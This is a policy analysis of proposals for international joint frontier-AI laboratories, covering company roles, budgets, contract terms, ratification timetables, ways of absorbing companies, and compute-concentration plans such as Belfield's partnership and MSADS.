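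The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project, commit money, and choose a site and private partners. Companies will already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the partnership promises in advance to buy the next one.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster with each generation of chips, a decision they would face every one to two years.
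4. The remaining private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period.
5. The partnership agrees with rivals, chiefly China, on monitoring and inspection. It does not invite them to join, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high.

Chips are the main incentive for companies to join. Once the partnership had trained a model, it could sell or transfer the chips it used to licensed companies and public agencies in member countries, then buy the next generation. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield stresses that no law would ban such a company from frontier work.

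If chipmakers sold only to the partnership, however, an outside company would be little better off than under a ban. The legal basis is also uncertain. Belfield identifies the Defense Production Act as the main law Washington might use, but it mostly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. That might support preferential sales, but exclusive sales would probably need a new law. Google would also have to give up its own hardware, because it trains its models on chips it designs.

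Companies would contribute money, chip designs, engineering staff and experience running large clusters. In return, they could profit from the models. The government would help secure land, permits, electricity and protection from spies. Users might reach the model through a central online service, or licensed firms in each country might receive the weights and adapt them. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations under international inspection.

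The US government would make the decisions. Allies and companies could raise concerns or leave at any time, but by the fourth phase leaving could mean losing access to the best chips.

Belfield prefers a partnership to nationalisation because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so cutting them off from AI profits could damage the whole stock market.

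To resist foreign intelligence services, companies might have to make staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, check their finances and relationships, and require them to ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder, and doubts that any company would adopt them unless its competitors had to do the same.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. Private projects come first only on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he says researchers have reached no consensus on the question.

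### Guerreschi's laboratory

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which appears to date from mid-2024, describes a laboratory open to every state and AI company. The laboratory would be part of a new intergovernmental organisation, alongside agencies for AI safety and IT security.

Companies would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property. They would receive a share of the laboratory's revenue, secured by long-term contracts in which states and client firms agreed to buy or license products before the laboratory developed them. The companies would also get permanent access to the laboratory's core AI systems, infrastructure and intellectual property, and could keep building their own models and applications within safety limits.

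The laboratory would need at least $15 billion to start. Most of this would come through project finance, which repays investors from the income a project is expected to earn. Investors could include sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private institutions, and arrangements such as non-voting shares would limit their influence.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative expects the laboratory to support itself within three to four years. But it also says that staying at the frontier would require funding to grow five- to tenfold each year, unless more efficient designs appeared. Two such increases would raise $15 billion to between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion before the laboratory was expected to support itself.

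Member states would run the consortium democratically. The proposal also promises citizens a share of control but includes no procedure for exercising it. The first seven states and companies to join would get temporary "decision making privileges". The proposal does not define these privileges or make clear whether "seven" means seven in total or seven of each. If an early member such as OpenAI received a vote, it would help govern a laboratory that was paying it.

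The initiative intends the terms to make partner companies' market value grow steadily, because it believes American companies must legally put their shareholders first. That belief is too simple, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh other goals. A company that expects to lead the industry by itself would also have little reason to accept a fraction of someone else's revenue.

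The initiative reported talks with the Geneva missions of four African and South American states and with three of the top five AI laboratories, but did not name them. By early 2026 Guerreschi was promoting a different project, a US–China AI treaty, through a coalition with running costs of $7,500 a month. No state or company is publicly known to have joined the laboratory.

### Sorting the proposals

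Some plans give companies more than one role. The table lists the most important role in each plan. It also includes two agreements that would regulate companies without creating a laboratory to develop AI.

| Proposal | Part given to companies | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Excluded | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| TAISC, with JAISL | Excluded | No training above 10²³ FLOP |
| Compute cap treaty | Excluded | No development or use above 10²⁴ FLOP |
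| MIRI's agreement | Excluded | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exception |
| Bengio's network | Excluded | Nonprofit laboratories do the work |
| CIGI's safety protocol | Regulated outsiders | Licences for manageable risks, but not for the laboratory's tier |
| *A Narrow Path*, with GUARD | Regulated outsiders | Safety conditions apply, but any part in GUARD is undefined |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Regulated outsiders | Development pauses if inspectors find unacceptable risk |
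| AI Safety Project | Suppliers | Developers give researchers access to models |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Suppliers | Developers may sell it their systems |
| Oxford blueprint | Suppliers | Firms may share data and build applications |
| MAIRI | Minority partners | Firms may join research projects |
| CFG's laboratory | Minority partners | Funding in return for some intellectual property, without a vote |
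| Belfield's partnership | Minority partners | Firms invest and profit, but Washington decides |
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's laboratory | Minority partners | Revenue shares and access to the technology |
| MacAskill's coalition | Shareholders | Non-voting equity, plus contracts to build the models |
| Airbus for AI | Shareholders | National companies or laboratories form a joint company |
| OpenSeek | Shareholders | Two companies merge on undefined terms |
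| Leicht's project | Bought out | Members buy selected firms |

Companies would have the strongest reason to lobby against ratification under the plans that exclude them from frontier work, because those plans offer them the least in return. Being a "minority partner" also means very different things in different plans. A company could go on building frontier models after leaving CFG's laboratory, but might not be able to after leaving Belfield's partnership in its later phases. Airbus for AI is the clearest example of a plan in which companies would help control the laboratory.

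### Public budgets and company spending

CFG's proposed budget for its European laboratory works out at about €10–12 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At about $1.15 to the euro, the four companies together would spend €10.5 billion, the laboratory's estimated annual cost, in about six days.

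| Plan | Average per year | Share of the companies' $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CFG's laboratory | €10.5 billion | 1.7% |
| CERN-inspired proposals for EU AI research | €14–20 billion | 2.3–3.2% |
| Leicht's project | $125 billion | 17% |

The second row uses a total of €100 billion over five to seven years, which Belfield says the European Commission was reportedly considering in 2024.

The comparison slightly understates how much more the companies spend than CFG would, because their total covers only capital spending, while CFG's budget also covers staff and energy. CFG would spend about €8 billion a year on chips, buildings and the connections between chips, or 1.3 per cent of the companies' total.

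But besides frontier training, the $725 billion pays for computers that run finished models, cloud services for other businesses, the companies' own search engines and social networks, and Amazon's warehouses. The Oxford blueprint projected that one leading AI cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026. At that price, $725 billion would buy 127 clusters, and CFG's annual budget would buy two. So the comparison doesn't show that a European laboratory couldn't afford to train a frontier model.

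The laboratory could not win a prolonged bidding contest for chips and engineers. Belfield's fourth phase would be even harder, because a partnership that bought most of the world's best chips would probably need hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Much of this money would have to come from private AI companies, which could then demand more than the right to be consulted.

### Terms the contracts would need

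The proposals don't settle most of the questions the companies' lawyers would ask, including how companies would be compensated. A compute cap could greatly reduce the value of a company whose main asset is a model that exceeds it. Setting a price will become harder as developers sell shares to the public, which Anthropic may soon do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially submitted a draft registration to US regulators. News of a treaty would move the share price, so the contract should fix a valuation date before negotiations become public.

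Intellectual property that companies contribute is harder to value. The laboratory Guerreschi proposes would receive a "portion" of it, so a company could hand over an old design and keep the methods behind its best model. ITER's licensing rules for existing technology work for patents, but a trade secret is no longer secret once a competitor's engineer learns it. In the partnership Belfield proposes, OpenAI and Anthropic staff might work on the same model. Each company would need to list what it was contributing and who could see it, and agree on rules for what would happen if the company left.

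Liability could fall on several parties. If a contractor trained the laboratory's model, a licensed firm adapted it, and criminals used it to disable a hospital, the hospital might sue the contractor, the firm or the laboratory, but international organisations often have immunity in national courts. Nuclear treaties usually make a plant's operator liable even if a supplier's part failed. A similar rule would help victims and reassure suppliers, but would give suppliers less reason to be careful.

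The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative raises the possibility that member states might one day relax their safeguards against losing control of AI, or even deliberately release a superintelligence. No ordinary contract could cover this most extreme case.

Investors would want to know what would happen to their money if the laboratory paused work for safety reasons. Non-voting shares prevent them from outvoting governments but do not settle whether they could sue over lost income. Project finance makes the problem worse because a long pause might leave the laboratory unable to repay its loans. The contract should therefore define a safety pause as a normal event and specify who bears its cost, though investors would expect higher returns for accepting that risk.

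Companies without votes can still have conflicts of interest. In Belfield's proposal, partner companies would advise governments on whether to build another cluster, and some would earn money from building it. The laboratory in Guerreschi's proposal would sell compliance certificates as well as AI services, so it would have a financial reason to approve its partners' products. A founding clause could bar board members and safety assessors from owning shares in contractors and require them to wait before working for one. It could also leave certification to a separate agency.

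### What companies asked for in 2026

The leading developers called for international coordination several times in 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic concluded in June that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A week later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

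In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would test companies' AI models but not build its own. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that he modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. AI companies would fund it, and it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Independent experts would run it and have up to 30 days to review a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Hassabis compared the body's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

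On 28 July, employees of the main developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The first 1,134 signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

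OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A joint laboratory might be one way to control the pace, but the letter's request does not mention one. One signatory, Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into a few hands. This objection would also apply to a joint laboratory with a monopoly.

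In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the general request into three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

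According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Hassabis was supportive but President Trump and the Chinese government were not.

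*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

No leading AI company is publicly known to have endorsed a joint frontier laboratory in 2026. OpenAI's leaders came closer in 2023, when they raised the idea of a government-founded project. Under the positions companies took in 2026, they would be regulated but remain independent and keep their models, staff and hardware. This is a much smaller concession than accepting a laboratory with a monopoly, which would take over a company's most valuable work. An evaluator may only learn its secrets and delay its products.

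Rivalry with China is another reason. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and Anthropic argues that democracies must lead AI development. These views conflict with Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory, but not necessarily with one run by a coalition of democracies. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. An allied laboratory might let companies coordinate lawfully, although his three steps do not include such a laboratory.

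In October, CERN and the European AI developer Mistral signed a statement of intent to build Flare, a model trained on simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. They gave no budget or timetable. Mistral gains access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets and can continue to sell its own general-purpose models.

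## Start-up timetables and the absorption of existing laboratories

The leading AI companies want to stay independent, so a joint laboratory that needs frontier models must persuade or compel them to join, or build everything itself. Absorbing existing companies, by transferring their staff, models or computing hardware to the joint laboratory, could save years. But few of the plans give an opening date, and even fewer explain how a company would be absorbed.

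### The stated schedules

| Proposal | Stated schedule |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | Treaty text by May 2024 and most major AI powers' signatures by November 2024, but no opening date |
| Compute cap treaty | In force 60 days after the second ratification, with no deadline for the agency |
| *A Narrow Path*, with GUARD | National measures immediately, to last 20 years, but no date for GUARD |
| CFG's laboratory | Possibly at work ten months after a formal proposal, with programmes of five to seven years |
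| Oxford blueprint | Frontier models possible within a few years, but no opening date |
| Airbus for AI | First product after three months |
| Leicht's project | Frontier model perhaps two years after launch |
| Belfield's partnership | After a pilot, a decision on a larger cluster every one to two years |
| MacAskill's coalition | Permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if sooner |
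| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's laboratory | Self-supporting within three to four years |

The proposals for MAIRI and for CIGI's laboratory list steps in order but give no dates. Those for Bengio's network, OpenSeek, the AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative have no timetable, and Scholefield and colleagues mention none for JAISL. Only MAGIC's schedule included calendar dates for a treaty, and both dates passed without a signature.

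Most of the other schedules count from a launch date that nobody has set. They also leave out negotiation, which can take longer than all the other steps. The annotated draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It cites START, the 1991 agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* predicts that pooled computing will probably be enough for frontier models "in the next few years", but adds that keeping up will probably take much more investment. The members' existing hardware could therefore stop being sufficient before a long negotiation ends.

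### Ban first, laboratory first, or both at once

Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and *A Narrow Path*, governments would restrict AI development first and create the institution later. The compute cap treaty relies on the same agency for inspections and research, so it would have neither if the agency were never created. Article V of the treaty requires governments to report their own large concentrations of hardware. They promise only to negotiate over admitting independent investigators. A government that suspected cheating could leave on six months' notice, after declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

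The ban would also have no planned end, since the agency is supposed to collect the evidence for lifting it. Safety research might then depend on voluntary payments, like those in the earlier MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It. Someone who wants a halt of several decades may accept this, but a government that signed expecting a share in safe AGI probably wouldn't, and might be among the first to leave.

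The CFG, Oxford, Airbus and Leicht plans start with the laboratory, and none of them makes it conditional on later restrictions. Without those restrictions, a successful laboratory would add another competitor to the race, while a failed one would have cost a great deal without restraining anyone. Leicht thinks any attempt cheaper than the one he proposes is likely to fail, because middle powers have tried for years without getting close to the frontier. Success could also make restrictions harder to agree on, since the founders would have an expensive laboratory to protect from a compute cap.

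Belfield would also form the partnership before reaching an agreement with China, but less depends on that last phase. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes national regulation, an international agency and an agreement on chips alongside the partnership, so some limits could apply even if the talks with China failed.

Other plans would introduce the ban and the laboratory together. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's monopoly to begin with a "simultaneous moratorium", and Cass-Beggs and colleagues put the limits and the laboratory in one protocol. In practice the ban would probably start first, because a laboratory takes time to build. If construction stalled, members would be in the same position as under a ban-first treaty, but if negotiators never agreed on a site or budget, members would have neither a ban nor a laboratory.

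A stalled ban seems easier to fix than an unrestrained laboratory, because governments can found a laboratory later but would struggle to close one after spending billions on it. This holds only if someone can enforce the ban in the meantime, so treaty drafters should create the inspectorate at the same time as the ban, even if the research laboratory has to wait.

### What a three-year delay could mean

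Suppose that governments sign a treaty and take three years to ratify it, about as long as CERN's members took to approve their second laboratory. One way to estimate how far AI would advance in that time is with task horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

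The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both put the doubling time at about four months. The institute's figure is for a stricter version of the horizon, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Three years are 36 months, which allows nine doublings:

2⁹ = 512

If the best model had a 16-hour horizon when governments signed the treaty, the best model when it took effect would have a horizon of 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The negotiators would have written their safety tests for two-day tasks.

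The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Between 2019 and 2025 it was about seven months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 35 times in three years, reaching about 14 working weeks instead of four years.

There are other reasons to distrust the extrapolation. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so almost all of the projected increase lies beyond what it can measure well. Its tasks have clear goals and easily checked results, whereas in a project lasting several years the aims may change and people have to cooperate. Progress has also depended on companies buying many more chips each year, and they may not be able to keep doing so. Progress could instead accelerate if AI takes over more of the research. Even if the horizon does become 500 times as long, the danger would not necessarily increase in proportion.

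Even at the slower rate, a test written when the treaty is signed could be out of date before it becomes binding. Drafters could put the tests and compute thresholds in an annex that a technical body can revise without further ratification.

Delay could also make absorption harder. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) warns that frontier AI may not stay concentrated and governable through identifiable infrastructure for long. A treaty organisation might be able to absorb five companies, but it would have little chance of absorbing two hundred.

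### Ways to absorb a company

In a voluntary merger, such as the one that would create OpenSeek, the owners agree to combine their companies. This keeps research teams together and could happen quickly if the owners were willing. But every company that refuses remains a competitor. A cross-border merger may also need approval under export controls and foreign investment rules, and Washington would be unlikely to approve OpenSeek.

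Governments could instead buy companies, as Leicht suggests for selected firms. They would get the model weights, code and hardware, but employees could still resign. Leicht notes that even firms close to the frontier are struggling. xAI is renting out computing power to Anthropic, and Meta's laboratory has had internal disputes. Such firms might sell more readily than the leaders, but the buyer would start with a weaker model.

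Secondment, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, is quicker than buying a company because it requires no valuation or sale. ITER already relies partly on it. A company could lend twenty engineers within weeks. They would bring experience but no chips or model weights, and would eventually take what they had learned back to their employer. Secondment therefore suits a laboratory's first year better than it suits a permanent monopoly.

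A government could also pass a law that transferred a company's weights, data centres or shares to the laboratory. None of the plans openly relies on this, but a monopoly like MAGIC's might need it if companies refused to cooperate. A state can normally transfer only assets in its own territory, so the US government would make the decision for most of the leading companies. The owners would probably sue over compensation. A long public debate before the law passed would give employees time to leave and companies time to move copies of their weights abroad. Even after a transfer, the government couldn't compel a company's researchers to do good work for the laboratory.

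The last method is to concentrate chips, as in the later phases of Belfield's partnership. Companies would keep their shares, staff and models but could no longer compete at the frontier alone. This would take several years, because the chips they already own would remain useful for that long. It would also need American support, because the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Losing access to chips could harm a company almost as much as losing its data centres, but the company would not have the right to compensation that usually comes with expropriation.

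A laboratory could combine these methods. It could start with seconded staff and rented hardware, and later buy companies or secure its own chip supply. The early stages would need much less agreement than the later ones.

### What OpenAI promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

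The promise in OpenAI's Charter would do little to get a joint laboratory started, because the laboratory would already have to be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. A laboratory that was still hiring could not use it. The Charter also names no outside body to judge whether a project is value-aligned or how close it is to success, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that its own project was closer.

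*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five new principles and omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a smaller commitment, because OpenAI would return to its own work afterwards. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles in its public policy agenda as the guide to its work.

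The promise appears to stand formally, because the Charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026 and the company is not publicly known to have withdrawn it. But the principles that OpenAI says it now follows do not include the promise, so no government should base a timetable on it.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) said that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of". As an alternative, it proposed an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. It did not commit OpenAI to joining the project.

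By late 2026 OpenAI's position was closer to the alternative. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They propose shared safety standards and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they do not propose a joint project. OpenAI no longer appears to be promoting the 2023 suggestion, although others can still take it up.

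### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would concentrate chips on a larger scale than Belfield's partnership would. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to gather most of the world's frontier computing power, for both training and running models, in one or a few monitored places. The IOCCR would begin with the largest existing data centres and might merge them over time. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only under its supervision, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

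IOCCR could use its own advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as developing safe systems and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Once conditions were more stable, states would regain some of the computing power to run approved models. They might divide it by quotas based on population and need.

The strategy builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MSADS would give this power to many states. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off computing hardware remotely, so that a majority could not shield a dangerous project. As a last resort, a state could attack a data centre with missiles. The organisation would place its facilities far from cities so that such an attack would kill few people.

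The laboratory's first governing structure would follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could make decisions that bound member states. A council of ministers had to agree to some of these decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the executive. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan in May 1950, governments signed the treaty in April 1951, and the institutions started work in the summer of 1952.

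That took about 27 months from proposal to operation, much less time than ITER. If task horizons doubled every four months, they would still grow about a hundredfold in that time.

The precedent is weaker in other ways. The High Authority regulated coal and steel companies, but the companies kept their mines and mills, which stayed in place. IOCCR would have to take control of the equipment and eventually move much of it. West Germany also had a strong reason to join, because membership let it replace controls that the wartime Allies had imposed on its industry. The United States is under no comparable controls and would give up its lead.

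The plan to start with existing data centres conflicts with the plan to keep data centres away from cities. xAI's Colossus, for example, is in Memphis. IOCCR could open quickly at sites like this, or wait years for remote sites where an attack would endanger fewer people.

To bring reluctant countries in, MSADS recommends that European states form an open coalition and warn that they might intervene against advanced AI built outside a common project. The pressure could rise from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and then missile strikes, with British and French nuclear weapons deterring retaliation. MSADS expresses uncertainty about whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. Besides risking war, such a threat could encourage the United States to spread its computing across many protected sites, making that computing harder to gather in a few places. The more conventional fallback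 is a US-led alliance of democracies that would pool computing power and pause when AI began to automate a substantial part of AI research.

### Starting before the treaty takes effect

Governments can begin work before every state has ratified the treaty. Under international law, they can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty allows it or they otherwise agree to, as ITER's members did. For a joint laboratory, this might cover staff exchanges, the choice of site and shared time on public supercomputers. In many countries, the government would still need parliament's approval to ban private training runs or spend billions on chips. A state can also normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty, so a company asked to hand over its models would have little assurance that the arrangement would last.

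Signatories can also create a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff, drafts rules and makes other arrangements for the permanent organisation. CERN's planning council of 1952 had a similar role. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of more than 300 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. The commission cannot carry out the treaty's on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. A commission for AI might likewise be able to develop monitoring tools before it had the right to enter a company's data centre.

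A temporary arrangement can also outlast its purpose. In 1948 governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally while they waited for an International Trade Organization. The United States never approved that organisation, and the provisional arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. An interim AI laboratory should therefore have an expiry date, or at least a fixed date for renegotiation like the one in Intelsat's interim agreements.

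The compute cap treaty provides for neither provisional application nor a preparatory commission. If its signatories observed the cap provisionally from the day they signed, companies would have less opportunity to rush through large training runs before it became binding. A preparatory commission could recruit staff, order chips and negotiate with companies during a three-year ratification instead of after it. Until the safety rules were in force, the commission should work only on small or existing models. Otherwise, governments would have opened a frontier laboratory before anyone had the legal power to stop it.
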